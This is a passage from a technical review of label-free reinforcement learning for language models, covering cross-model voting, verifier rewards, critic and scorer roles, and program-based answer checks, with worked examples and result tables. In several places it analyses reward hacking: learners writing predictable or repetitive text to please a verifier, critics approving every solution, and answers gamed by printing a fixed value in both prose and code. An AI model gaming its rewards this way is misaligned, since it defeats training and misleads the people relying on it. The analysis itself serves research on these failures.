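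Yang and colleagues also tried rings of three models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct together with Qwen3-1.7B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini or IBM's Granite-3.3-2B. Four of the five models beat self-voting by 1.2 to 1.6 points, and Qwen3-1.7B tied with it. The third model did not clearly help the original pair. Llama averaged 44.7% in the ring and 43.9% in the pair, and Qwen2.5-3B averaged 48.5% and 49.3%, though the pair had the advantage of reworded questions. Adding a third model doesn't make any one label more reliable, because each model in a ring still gets its label from a single partner.

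### Whether the learner votes on its own label

The obvious way to get a more reliable label from several models is to pool their votes. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd*, did this with four models of similar size from different developers. In their method, RLCCF (reinforcement learning from coevolutionary collective feedback), each model produces 16 rollouts, and a single vote over all 64 answers sets the label for all four models. Each model then trains on its own 16 rollouts.

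Each vote is weighted by its model's self-consistency, which is the share of that model's 16 rollouts that gave its most common answer. The label is the answer with the largest total weight.

The learner's own votes count towards its label, because the sum runs over all four models. A quarter of the rollouts used to produce each label are then rewarded using that label, so RLCCF is only partly decoupled. The weighting can make the learner's share much larger than a quarter. Self-consistency raises both the number of votes for a model's favourite answer and the weight of each vote, so the model adds a total weight of 16 times the square of its self-consistency to that answer. A model that is twice as consistent as another therefore adds four times as much weight to its favourite answer.

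Suppose that on the fraction question, model A answers 109 in 14 of its 16 rollouts and 142, the correct answer, in the other two. The other three models each answer 142 seven times and give nine different wrong numbers once each. In a plain count, 142 wins by 23 votes to 14. With RLCCF's weights, each of A's votes counts 0.875 and each of the others' counts 0.4375, so 109 wins by 12.25 to 10.94 and becomes the label. Each of A's two correct rollouts then gets an advantage of −2.65, and the other models learn nothing from this question because none of their rollouts matches the label. If A's votes were left out when choosing its own label, the label would be 142 and each of A's two correct rollouts would get +2.65.

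Yuan and colleagues justify the weights by showing that self-consistency correlates strongly with accuracy on MATH-500, with coefficients of 0.89 to 0.99. But they computed the coefficients separately for each model, so the results show only that a given model is more often right when its answers agree, whereas the vote has to compare different models. Training on agreement also raises self-consistency whether or not the answers are right, so a model that drifts towards a wrong answer gains weight in the vote.

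The weights helped slightly in the experiments. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests after training on 700 questions. The last row is for a majority vote of all four models at test time.

| Model | Untrained | Self-voting | Pooled, equal votes | Pooled, weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.92 | 40.31 | 39.74 | 40.60 |
| GLM-4-9B | 32.99 | 36.96 | 37.44 | 38.48 |
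| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 34.51 | 39.65 | 39.54 | 39.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.68 | 24.00 | 25.09 | 25.51 |
| All four voting | 48.70 | 48.06 | 49.61 | 50.90 |

Pooling with equal votes did slightly worse than self-voting for two of the four models. Pooling with weighted votes did better for all four, by 0.15 to 1.5 points. The gain in the group vote's accuracy is more interesting, because self-voting lowered that accuracy. A model that trains on its own votes becomes more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones, which makes it harder for the other models to outvote. The paper reports the group's gain as 4.51%, a relative figure that amounts to 2.2 points, or 28 more correct answers on OlympiadBench, five on MATH-500, three on AMC and none on AIME.

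RLCCF also needs fewer rollouts to train all four models. It used 64 per question in total, while the self-voting runs used 64 for each model, or 256 in total.

Confidence weights make the most sense when the models have different specialities. In a smaller experiment, Yuan and colleagues paired a mathematics model with a programming model on 100 questions of each kind. The pair kept improving on the mixture during training, while each model alone did well only in its own field.

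Studies that combine models' answers without training disagree on whether weighting the models helps. Liu weighted four strong models by their measured accuracy and found no benefit on any of seven tests. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) estimates each model's reliability from unlabelled answers and reports a large benefit. On questions where the correct answer did not win the vote outright, its method was 55.5% accurate, against 6.2% for a majority vote. It also found no evidence that weights fitted with correct answers did better. Neither paper weights a model by its confidence on each question, which is the part of RLCCF that can go wrong.

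Weighting the votes doesn't help when every model makes the same mistake. Liu read the six GPQA questions on which all four models gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. Two were grading errors, and the other four came from shared conventions or assumptions. In one of those four, every model gave an enthalpy per mole where the answer key had it per gram.

### Whether the partner also trains

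A fixed partner is simpler to run because, like a frozen teacher, it can label every question in advance. In the Qwen2.5-7B experiment, the learner reached 55.8% with a fixed 3B partner and 57.4% when the partner trained too, probably because the partner's labels improved. Every label-free method that Yang and colleagues tried raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH-500 by 7 to 11 points, and a fixed partner misses those gains. In the two-model equations, a learner with a fixed partner also ends up with the partner's majority answer on every question, so a long run with a weak partner would limit the learner to the partner's level.

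Liu tested fixed partners with a method simpler than reinforcement learning. The learner writes eight solutions to each question, a program keeps up to two whose answers match the label, and the learner trains on those as worked examples. The program drops solutions with any other answer, whereas GRPO would train the learner to make them less likely. The process runs only once, so mistakes can't compound over repeated rounds.

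The questions were 6,000 word problems from GSM8K. Liu took the label from three sources in turn: the learner's own majority answer, the majority answer of three other models (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B), and the correct answer. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two learners.

| Learner | Label | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
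| | Other models' majority | +4.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| | Correct answer | +5.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Own majority | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| | Other models' majority | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| | Correct answer | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

The best evidence here for outside labels is the 1.5B learner's result on MATH-500, where training on them produced most of the gain that correct answers did and three times the gain from the learner's own votes. On GSM8K, the source of the training questions, both kinds of unchecked label made the learner worse. GPQA scores barely changed with any of the labels, and 0.7 points there is about one question.

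For the 7B learner, labels from other models beat the learner's own on GSM8K but did worse on MATH-500 and GPQA, although Liu writes that they matched or beat the learner's own on every test. On GSM8K, training on the outside labels also beat training on the correct answers by four points, which is hard to attribute to better labels. Liu ran each setting once and advises relying only on the broad ordering of the results.

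Liu attributes the narrowing to the 7B learner's more reliable votes. The partners' relative strength could also explain it. Two of the three partners had 7 billion parameters, far more than the 1.5B learner but the same as the 7B one. A small model trained on larger models' labels may improve because those labels are more accurate, whether or not the larger models make different mistakes from its own. A third learner, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already scored 76% on MATH-500, and no labels improved it, not even the correct answers.

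### When there is no short answer to match

Majority voting needs answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for essays, advice or most of what people ask chatbots. Code is a partial exception because programs can be compared by their outputs. Liu ran four models' programs on about 25 shared inputs for each of 164 programming problems. Where all four behaved identically, 95.2% of the agreed programs passed separate tests, compared with 52.9% where they differed.

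For open-ended text, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, have the partner score the learner's writing. The partner, which they call the verifier, does not write a reply or a verdict. It reads the learner's response and computes how likely it would have been to write each token itself:

reward for a token = ln(probability the verifier gives that token, after the question and the text before it)

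The reward is −0.11 for a token that the verifier gives a probability of 0.9, and −4.6 for one that it gives a probability of 0.01. The algorithm compares each reward with those at the same position in the other seven responses and passes the result to GRPO.

Models from different families split words into different tokens, so the algorithm has to align them. Suppose the learner splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", while the verifier splits it into "unhappi" and "ness", with log-probabilities of −1.4 and −0.1. "Un" covers two of the seven letters in "unhappi", so it gets two sevenths of −1.4, or −0.4. "Happiness" gets the remaining −1.0 plus the −0.1 for "ness", or −1.1.

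Gorbett and Shirazi trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on open-ended requests. Two larger models judged pairs of responses to 805 test prompts. The trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of comparisons with their starting versions. Gorbett and Shirazi also say that their method matches direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of responses marked as better and worse. But their model won only 44.0% of comparisons with the one trained that way. Against the same model, the starting version won 40.8%.

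They also varied the verifier while keeping Qwen2.5-0.5B as the learner, a useful check that few papers in this area make.

| Source of the reward | Win rate against the untrained learner | Win rate against Qwen's own instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| A network with random weights | 55.8 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B itself | 63.0 | 25.2 |
| A Gemma model from Google | 70.0 | 34.0 |
| Entropy reward, no verifier | 58.0 | 16.0 |

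Training against a verifier with random weights, which contains no information about language, still improved on the untrained model, so part of every gain in the table doesn't come from the verifier's ability to judge answers. Using the separate model as the verifier scored 14 points higher than using the random network and 7 points higher than using the learner's own starting weights. The paper's main text and appendix name different Gemma models as the verifier, which matters for anyone repeating the experiment.

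### Can a learner game the score?

Gorbett and Shirazi write that the signal "cannot be gamed through self-consistency" because the verifier is independent. This is true in the narrow sense that agreement among the learner's own rollouts does not increase the reward. But the learner can still raise its reward without giving better answers, by writing whatever is most predictable to the verifier.

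The mathematics in their own appendix shows how. If the reward is the log-probability of the whole response, the learner's average reward is

average reward = −(entropy of the learner's responses) − KL(learner ‖ verifier)

The second term rewards the learner for writing like the verifier, which is the paper's goal, but the first rewards it for having less variety. Suppose a question has two acceptable replies, and the verifier gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A learner that copies these proportions gets an average reward of −0.67, while one that always gives the first reply gets −0.51. The best strategy is therefore to give one fixed reply to each question, whether or not it is true. Text that repeats itself also tends to score highly, as it does with an entropy reward, because a separate model usually gives it high probability too.

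The paper relies on the KL penalty in GRPO to limit drift towards the verifier, but its training details set the penalty's weight to zero. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that the learner could drift towards the verifier's style or collapse onto the outputs it favours. They saw neither, but trained for a single pass over 5,000 prompts and did not test longer runs.

Some of the paper's sample responses suggest a milder version of the problem. Asked for the capital of Australia, the original model answered "Canberra" and stopped. After training, it falsely added that Canberra is the country's largest city, lies on the northern coast and has over 3 million people. Another trained model solved 3x + 10 = 5(x − 2) and got 0 instead of 10. Even one of the paper's examples of a win, a summary of *Matilda*, wrongly gives the heroine a supportive family and makes her teacher her aunt. Fluent, conventional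 sentences score well whether or not they are accurate, and the judges in the win-rate tests may have the same bias.

This error also does not cancel across a batch, because the preference for the verifier's style is present on every question. Wilson and colleagues found that rewards which favour one type of response on every question, such as those from a learned reward model, produced updates that fell measurably short of the answer-key direction. A trainer who uses this reward should track accuracy on a set of factual questions with known answers, since the reward will keep rising even if accuracy falls.

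### A partner that judges

A partner can also read a response and say whether it is right. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, built a training method on this, with four copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that train separately. For each question, the program picks a copy at random to write a solution, another draw to criticize it, and another to read both and give a score from 1 (fatally wrong) to 3 (correct). The rewards are

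solver's reward = (score − 1)/2

critic's reward = 1 − solver's reward

The scorer gets no reward for its verdict and loses a point if it breaks the required format. The critic therefore loses its reward when the solution is correct, which gives it a reason to look for real faults.

When Xue and colleagues removed the scorer and let the critics' verdicts set the rewards, the models learned to approve every solution, and the average reward rose towards 1. When they removed the critic, the reward started high and fell as the models became stricter judges. Both versions ended up worse than the untrained model. With all three roles, the average reward stayed near 0.5, which the paper treats as a sign of stable training. However, the average would be 0.5 no matter how bad the judging was, because the solver's and critic's rewards add up to 1 on every solution.

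The advantage of a judge is that it can score code, science questions and open-ended work. A trained model answering alone improved by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on each of seven tests. The paper's largest gain, 19.8 points on GSM8K, came when several agents worked through a conversation framework. Before training, that framework had cut the score from 84.0% to 52.6%, so training recovered about two thirds of the loss.

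Yang and colleagues compared Co-RL with CoMAS on the same tests and the same mixture of training questions. Co-RL averaged 63.0% and CoMAS 58.9%, with the widest gap on MATH-500, where Co-RL scored 68.6% and CoMAS 55.8%. They took the CoMAS scores from the original CoMAS paper, which also reports a self-voting score of 56.8% on MATH-500. Co-RL beat that score by 11.8 points, but it led self-voting on MATH-500 by at most about 5 points in Yang and colleagues' main results, where the self-voting scores apparently come from before any collapse. Differences between the two groups' training set-ups therefore probably explain part of Co-RL's lead over CoMAS.

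Liu provides better evidence for votes over judges, comparing several selection methods on the same 12 candidate answers to each question, all from one large Qwen model. On 674 olympiad problems, the most common answer was right 65.4% of the time. Selecting by the Qwen model's scores of its own candidates gave 62.2%, and choosing the candidate that three other models' answers supported gave 72.6%. The judge was the model that had written the candidates, so a separate judge might do better. Unlike a vote, a judge also reads the learner's text during training, so the learner can be rewarded for wording that raises the judge's score.

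### One model in several roles

Prompting one model to play several roles takes less compute than running several models. Xue and colleagues trained a single model to act as solver, critic and scorer. When it drafted five answers and then wrote a final one after reading them, it scored 0.19% below the untrained model, and in a debate format it scored 0.16% below. Four separately trained copies gained 2.02% and 1.75% respectively. The number of rounds per question also grew with the number of models, from two to eight, so the gains may not come only from using separate models. In a separate test with two models, a Qwen and a Llama did better together than two copies of Qwen, by 2.1 to 2.8% in three of the four test formats.

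Two separately trained copies of a model start out with identical mistakes, so at first neither can correct the other's wrong majority answers. Unlike one model with two prompts, though, the copies diverge during training, so a habit that one picks up by chance will not automatically appear in the other's labels. Yang and colleagues included such pairs in their same-family setting, which did better than self-voting but worse than pairing models from different families.

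With one set of weights there is no separate drift, and the gains come from reading the question in more than one way. Self-Harmony, a method that *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes, labels a question with the answer that has the highest harmonic mean of its vote shares on the original question and on a variant. This penalizes answers that are popular on only one version. Suppose 109 gets seven of eight votes on the original fraction question and none on the variant, while 142 gets one vote on the original and four of eight on the variant. Pooled votes would pick 109, by seven to five. The harmonic mean is 0 for 109 and 0.2 for 142, so Self-Harmony picks 142, the correct answer. The learner's own rollouts still help to choose the label, so a mistake that appears under both wordings can still win.

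*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) goes further and uses one model as both teacher and learner. The model takes a majority vote over its own answers, and the winning answer is added to the teacher's prompt. The learner, which doesn't see that answer, trains to match the teacher's predictions token by token. This gives much more feedback than a single reward per rollout, but the teacher's extra information is still the model's own vote. Gains were largest where the majority answer was right but the model was unsure, close to zero where the model was already certain, and negative where it was confidently wrong.

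## Checking written reasoning against an executed program

A model can also solve a question once in prose and once as a program. A computer runs the program, and training rewards the prose solution if the two answers match. Of the four second sources, only this one relies partly on something other than a language model. But a model still writes the program, and if it misunderstands the question, the program may contain the same misunderstanding.

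### A word problem solved twice

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, give an example about a bakery. It bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. The question is how many loaves are left. A model answering in prose adds 93 and 39 to get 132, then works out 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. But returned loaves add to the stock, so the answer is 74. A short program for the same question could be:

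```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
print(baked - sold + returned)
```

This prints 74, so the answers differ and the prose solution earns nothing. The arithmetic in the prose was correct, but it was based on a misreading of "returned". If the program's last line had subtracted the returned loaves, it would have printed 62, and the wrong solution would have earned the full reward.

The comparison therefore helps with misreadings only if writing code leads the model to read the question differently. Writing code sometimes does this, perhaps because the model has to give each number a name and a role. In *Parrot*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 sort the errors of two models trained on word problems. The models misread questions in both prose and code, but less often in code. About half of the errors in prose were miscalculations, and about a quarter of the errors in code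 came from badly defined variables.

### How much the program depends on the prose

The program can solve the question from its text alone, test a proposed answer, or restate the steps of the prose solution. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5. A prose solution that adds the 333 multiples of 3 to the 200 multiples of 5 gets 533, because it counts the multiples of 15 twice. A program that restates those steps also prints 533. A program written from the question alone could test all 1,000 numbers and print 467, the correct answer.

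A program can test a proposed answer when the question gives a condition that the answer must satisfy. In the earlier example about Sam's 20-day job, the program can put the number of missed days, d, into 60(20 − d) − 30d and compare the result with the $660 he ends up with. An answer of 6 gives 660 and passes, and an answer of 9 gives 390 and fails. But if the program leaves out the deduction, 9 passes and 6 fails. The bakery question has no such condition, so the only way to test an answer is to solve the problem again.

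| What the program does | Detects arithmetic slips | Detects a wrong method | Detects a misread question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the question from its text | Yes | If it uses a different method | If the code reflects a different reading |
| Tests a proposed answer | Yes | Yes | If the test states the condition correctly |
| Restates the prose steps | Yes | No | No |

### Program-aided prompting

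Letting a program do the calculation became popular in 2022 through *PAL* and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which proposed similar methods in the same month. Both methods rely on prompting, without training the model. The prompt contains a few examples of questions solved as programs, the model writes a program for the new question, and a Python interpreter runs it.

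Gao and colleagues measured how much the arithmetic matters by replacing one number in each GSM8K word problem with a random one of up to seven digits. The accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, fell from 65.6% to 23.1% when it wrote prose solutions, but only from 72.0% to 61.2% when it wrote programs. In 16 of the 25 prose solutions they checked, the reasoning was nearly identical to that for the original numbers, so most of the failures were in the arithmetic.

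Chen and colleagues tested something close to a program that restates the prose. They had a calculator recompute the equations in Codex's prose solutions.

| Codex's solution | GSM8K | AQuA | SVAMP | TabMWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 63.1 | 45.3 | 76.4 | 65.2 |
| Prose with a calculator | 65.4 | 45.3 | 77.0 | 65.8 |
| Program | 71.6 | 54.1 | 85.2 | 73.2 |

The calculator added at most 2.3 points, while writing a program added 8 to 9. Chen and colleagues attribute the calculator's smaller gain to their software's rigid method of extracting equations, which missed many calculations. Some of the gap could also arise because writing a program changes how the model works through the question.

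Voting removes much of the advantage of programs over prose on school-level problems. On GSM8K, Gao and colleagues found that programs beat prose by 6.4 points with one attempt per question, and by 2.4 points with a vote over 40 attempts. Random mistakes produce scattered answers, which rarely win a vote. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, Chen and colleagues found a gap of about 24 points both with and without voting. They attribute it mainly to miscalculations with numbers in the millions. Since label-free training already uses votes, program checks should help most where calculations are long or the numbers are large.

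### Giving checked rollouts more votes

Liao and colleagues built program checks into training on the unlabelled questions of a test. Their method, T³RL (March 2026), works as follows:

1. The learner produces 64 rollouts on a question.
2. For each rollout, another language model, the verifier, reads the question and the rollout and writes a Python program.
3. An interpreter runs the program. If its output equals the rollout's final answer, the rollout counts as verified.
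4. Each verified rollout gets five votes and every other rollout gets one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label.
5. GRPO updates the learner on 32 of the 64 rollouts, with a reward of 1 for each one that matches the pseudo-label.

The instructions tell the verifier not to assume the rollout is correct and to prefer recomputing the answer from the question, but they allow it to use the rollout as a hint. The verifier's program is therefore less independent of the rollout than one written from the question alone.

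Suppose the verifier's program prints 142, the correct answer, for seven of the eight rollouts on the earlier fraction question. For the remaining one, which is one of the rollouts ending in 109, the program repeats the rollout's mistake and prints 109.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Verified | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142 (correct) | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| 109 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 43 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

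The label is now 142, so the advantages are the same as with an answer key. The label would still be 142 if the verifier repeated the mistake for two of the four rollouts, but if it did so for three, 109 would win by 16 votes to 15.

Giving verified rollouts more weight cannot make the correct answer win if too few rollouts reach it. Suppose a learner gives only two answers across 64 rollouts, and the verifier confirms all the correct rollouts and none of the wrong ones. The correct answer then needs at least 11 rollouts to win. If no rollout is verified, each gets one vote, and the method is the same as self-voting. A learner that has collapsed to answering "1" everywhere would therefore still earn the full reward on most questions, even if every program printed the right answer. Skipping questions with no verified rollout would avoid this, but it would also discard correct majorities that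 the verifier failed to confirm.

The method is only partly decoupled because the rollouts being rewarded still help choose their own label. Its protection comes from the verifier, which is not trained on the votes and therefore doesn't drift with the learner.

### Results and controls

Liao and colleagues trained five small models on three mathematics tests. The table shows accuracy after self-voting and after tool-weighted voting.

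| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 → 20.8 | 48.9 → 50.9 | 73.0 → 74.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 3.5 → 4.1 | 28.6 → 30.7 | 63.2 → 65.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 36.4 → 40.0 | 71.7 → 74.2 | 88.4 → 89.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7.5 → 8.3 | 16.9 → 19.9 | 40.0 → 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3 → 17.1 | 31.3 → 34.2 | 61.6 → 63.3 |

Tool-weighted voting scores higher in all fifteen comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance, but the individual gains are small. In twelve comparisons, the gain is no larger than the bigger of the two reported standard deviations. The paper's headline improvement of 31.6% is a gain of 5 points on AIME 2024, or one and a half questions out of 30.

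The method can help only where the plain majority is wrong, which Liao and colleagues found far more often on harder questions. Accuracy after self-voting shows the size of this effect most clearly, because a model trained that way mostly repeats its majority answer. The levels below are from MATH-500, and the results are for Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
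| Self-voting | 95.0 | 88.0 | 85.0 | 69.7 | 47.0 |
| Tool-weighted voting | 95.2 | 88.2 | 87.3 | 72.0 | 49.0 |

Liao and colleagues say that the relative gain grows with difficulty. In percentage points, the gain is about the same at levels 3, 4 and 5, even though self-voting is wrong far more often at level 5. The checks therefore seem unable to correct many of the wrong majorities on the hardest questions.

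Much of the gain does not come from running code. In one control, the verifier judged each rollout without running anything. These are the AIME 2024 scores for Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B:

| How the label is chosen | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Verifier judges without running code | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Verifier runs code | 20.8 | 21.7 |

Running code accounts for half the gain with the small verifier and less than a third with the large one. A larger verifier probably makes fewer arithmetic mistakes without running code. *T1*, a study of small models as verifiers, found that such models struggle to check numerical calculations even after training on the judgments of larger models.

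Three other controls matter for anyone who wants to use the method:

- **The weight.** Five votes per verified rollout gave better scores than two, ten or counting only verified rollouts. Liao and colleagues report the scores for the best weight, and finding it took an answer key.
- **The learner's access to tools.** When the learner ran code itself and voted on the results, it did worse than with ordinary self-voting. Their explanation is that the vote then mixes mistakes in reasoning with mistakes in using the tool.
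- **The number of rollouts.** With 16 rollouts, tool-weighted voting already beat self-voting with 64 on AIME 2024. At the maximum lengths, even counting the verifier's programs, that takes about a third as many tokens.

A weak verifier makes training worse. With a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier, a learner of the same size scored 32.0% on MATH-500, compared with 34.6% with self-voting. Some of the verifier's programs did not run. Others contained only comments and a line that printed the rollout's own answer, which counted as verification. Because each copied answer gets five votes, a learner could also be rewarded for writing rollouts whose answers a weak verifier tends to copy.

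### How often programs repeat a wrong majority

The T³RL experiments do not measure whether programs make different mistakes from prose. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, provide some evidence on this without training any models. They tested three models with between 8 and 30 billion parameters on 150 recent competition questions. Each model's majority answer came from 16 prose solutions. The same model then wrote either eight more prose solutions or eight programs from the question alone, and a new answer replaced the majority answer if enough of the eight agreed on it.

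The table covers only the cases where the original majority was wrong, and requires five of the eight to agree.

| Eight new attempts | Too few usable answers | No five agree | Five repeat the wrong answer | Five agree on another answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 4.8% | 59.9% | 30.8% | 4.5% |
| Programs | 29.1% | 40.4% | 10.6% | 19.9% |

Programs repeated the wrong majority answer about a third as often as prose did, partly because programs often produced no usable answer. Among cases with at least five usable answers, programs repeated the error 15% of the time and prose 32%. So the same model seems to make partly different mistakes when it writes a program, but many are the same.

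Replacing the majority answer only when at least six of eight programs agreed corrected 2.6 wrong majority answers per 100 cases and replaced no correct ones. About a third of the replacements swapped one wrong answer for another. In training, using one of these wrong replacements as the label would reinforce a new mistake if any rollout gave that answer, and would otherwise have no effect.

When the majority answer was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 solutions only 43% of the time. In the other 57% of cases, weighting the votes could not have produced a correct label, because a weighted vote can only choose an answer that one of the solutions gave. Using the program's output directly as the label would not solve this either, since no solution would match it.

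Ma and Zhang also had gpt-oss-20b write programs, then compared running them with having the model predict their output. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while using the predicted outputs changed no answers. The gain came from only five distinct questions, so it is weak evidence that running the code helps.

### Training prose and programs together

The closest counterpart to co-training would use the majority answer among a model's programs to label its prose solutions, and vice versa. None of these studies does that without an answer key. The *Parrot* training method of Jin and colleagues comes nearest, but it uses correct answers. It teaches a model to pick out the key facts in a question, write a program from them, and then write a prose solution based on the program and its intermediate results. In the reinforcement learning stage, a program earns the full reward only if its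 answer and the prose solution's answer are both correct.

On MathQA, a set of word problems, this training (before the reinforcement learning stage) raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy in prose from 22.6% to 48.8%, while its accuracy with programs rose only from 46.0% to 46.7%. The prose solutions became about as accurate as the programs they were based on. This is a good way to improve prose, but it would make agreement a poor reward, because prose written from a program will usually repeat the program's mistakes. A trainer who wants to reward agreement has to generate the two solutions separately.

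A model that writes both solutions can easily cheat by giving 1 as its written answer and writing a program that prints 1. Ma and Zhang discard programs that only print a fixed value, which would block the simplest version of this. But a program that prints 2 − 1 would pass that filter, so the trainer still needs to check whether the model gives the same answer to unrelated questions.

*JURY-RL* (2026) uses a formal proof instead of a program. A prover tries to prove that the most common answer among the learner's rollouts is correct. In training with Qwen2.5-7B, also checking the second and third most common answers took more computation without improving accuracy. A single attempt can fail to prove a correct answer, so a failed proof is weak evidence that the answer is wrong, and the paper recommends making several attempts.

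### What running a program establishes

Running a program shows what it prints, but not whether it is the right program for the question. Ma and Zhang list three requirements for a correct answer: the model must find a valid solution, translate it faithfully into code, and write code that runs. The interpreter checks only whether the code runs.

In an example from Gao and colleagues, a question lists a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, two tables, a cabbage, two onions and three fridges, and asks how many vegetables there are. The program in their prompt stores the vegetables with their quantities and adds them up to get 7. The interpreter only does the addition, so the model has to decide what counts as a vegetable. If a model left out the potatoes, the program would print 5 every time.

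Errors can also occur after the program has run. Chen and colleagues describe a question about when two trains meet. The program correctly prints 2.05 hours, which the model must still add to 11 am to get 1:03 pm. A model that reads 2.05 as two hours and five minutes would answer 1:05 pm.

Formal proofs have the same gap, because a proof checker confirms that a statement follows from its premises, but not that the statement matches the question. A model that translates "m + n" as the numerator alone could prove that the answer is 109.

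These errors matter more in training than in a single answer because they can be systematic. A model that usually treats returned goods as a loss will do so in both prose and code across many questions, and rewarding the agreement reinforces the error.

A trainer can make programs more independent of the written reasoning by asking for a different method. Ma and Zhang told the model to compute the answer by means such as exhaustive search or exact arithmetic. If the program had to use a formula, it first had to check that formula on small cases. This should help with errors of method, such as counting the multiples of 15 twice, but it won't help when the model searches for the wrong thing.

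### Subjects without a useful program

Programs suit questions that are hard because they require calculation or search, such as most school and competition mathematics and questions about financial tables. They also suit some logic puzzles. Liao and colleagues tested puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth, and had the verifier write each puzzle as logical constraints for a solver called Z3.

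Other questions have short answers but nothing to calculate. For "What is the capital of Australia?", the only simple program prints "Canberra", which just repeats what the model remembers. A program could look the answer up in a database, but the evidence would then come from the database.

Turning a judgment into numbers does not help much either. *MuSR* (2023) tested programs on stories in which the reader must assign people to tasks. The model scores each person's skill at each task and each pair's teamwork, then writes a program that adds up the scores for each option. The addition is exact, but each score is still the model's own judgment of the story.

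A program can check only part of the reasoning in a science question. It can do the arithmetic in a chemistry problem, but the model has to supply the formula and the units. In one GPQA question, four models all gave an enthalpy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. A program written by any of them would probably have used moles too.

Creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks may have several good outcomes, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes that their quality can depend on context, preferences or long-term consequences. A program can check that a summary has fewer than 100 words, but a model rewarded for passing that check would learn only to keep its summaries short.

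## Combining sources and testing whether they helped

Researchers have combined sources of agreement so that one makes up for another's weakness. A slowly updated teacher model resists sudden drift, but it starts with the same wrong answers as the model being trained. Rephrasing a question can expose a misreading, but the same model answers both versions, so both answers may share the same error. The gains over the best single method are mostly small, and chance, extra training data or a favorable choice of checkpoint can each produce a gain of that size.

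### A slow teacher that reads both wordings

Zhang and colleagues call their combined method Co-rewarding-III. The learner and the slow teacher each produce eight rollouts on the original question and eight on the reworded one. The teacher's majority answer to each version labels the learner's rollouts on the other.

Suppose the learner is starting to answer 1 whatever the question. On each wording of the fraction question, five of its rollouts end in 1 and three end in 142, the correct answer. The teacher lags behind the learner, so its majority answer is still 109 on the original wording and 142 on the reworded one.

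| Learner's rollouts on | Exchanged votes | Slow teacher | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 1 | 109 | 142 |
| Reworded question | 1 | (not used) | 109 |

Exchanging the learner's own votes doesn't help, because both votes are 1. With the combined method, the three correct rollouts on the original question each get an advantage of +1.29. The label 109 matches none of the rollouts on the reworded question, so it has no effect there.

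If the teacher had labelled each wording with its own vote, the same advantages would have gone to the correct rollouts on the reworded question instead. All the protection in this example therefore comes from the teacher, not the exchange. Zhang and colleagues do not test the combined method with the exchange removed, so their results can't show whether the exchange helps.

The table averages their scores over three models and four mathematics tests (MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME24).

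| Training set | Self-voting | Exchanged votes | Slow teacher | Both | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 51.1 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| DAPO-14k | 46.6 | 48.2 | 52.8 | 52.9 | 55.4 |

The combination beat the better single scheme by 0.3 points on MATH and by less than 0.1 on DAPO-14k. It scored highest of the three schemes in 13 of the 24 individual comparisons, including five of six on AMC but only one of six on GSM8K. Its main advantage is that it did about as well as the better scheme on both data sets, so a trainer would not have to guess which single scheme suits the data. It needs 32 rollouts per question, twice as many as either scheme alone.

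Zhang and colleagues report that the combination improved on the slow teacher by an average of 1.72% in relative terms, or 0.4 percentage points. About three quarters of that gain comes from AMC, which has only 83 questions.

### Two model families and two wordings

Yang and colleagues combine three kinds of diversity in Co-RL+, the version of Co-RL used for their main results. The partner is a separately trained model, it comes from a different family, and one of the two models reads reworded questions. When they added these one at a time, accuracy averaged over four language models and seven tests rose at each step, from 47.9% with self-voting to 49.8% with all three.

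All four models improved, by 0.8 to 3.4 points. But half of the average rise comes from AMC and GPQA, and the untrained models scored close to chance on GPQA. The average rise over the other five tests is 1.4 points.

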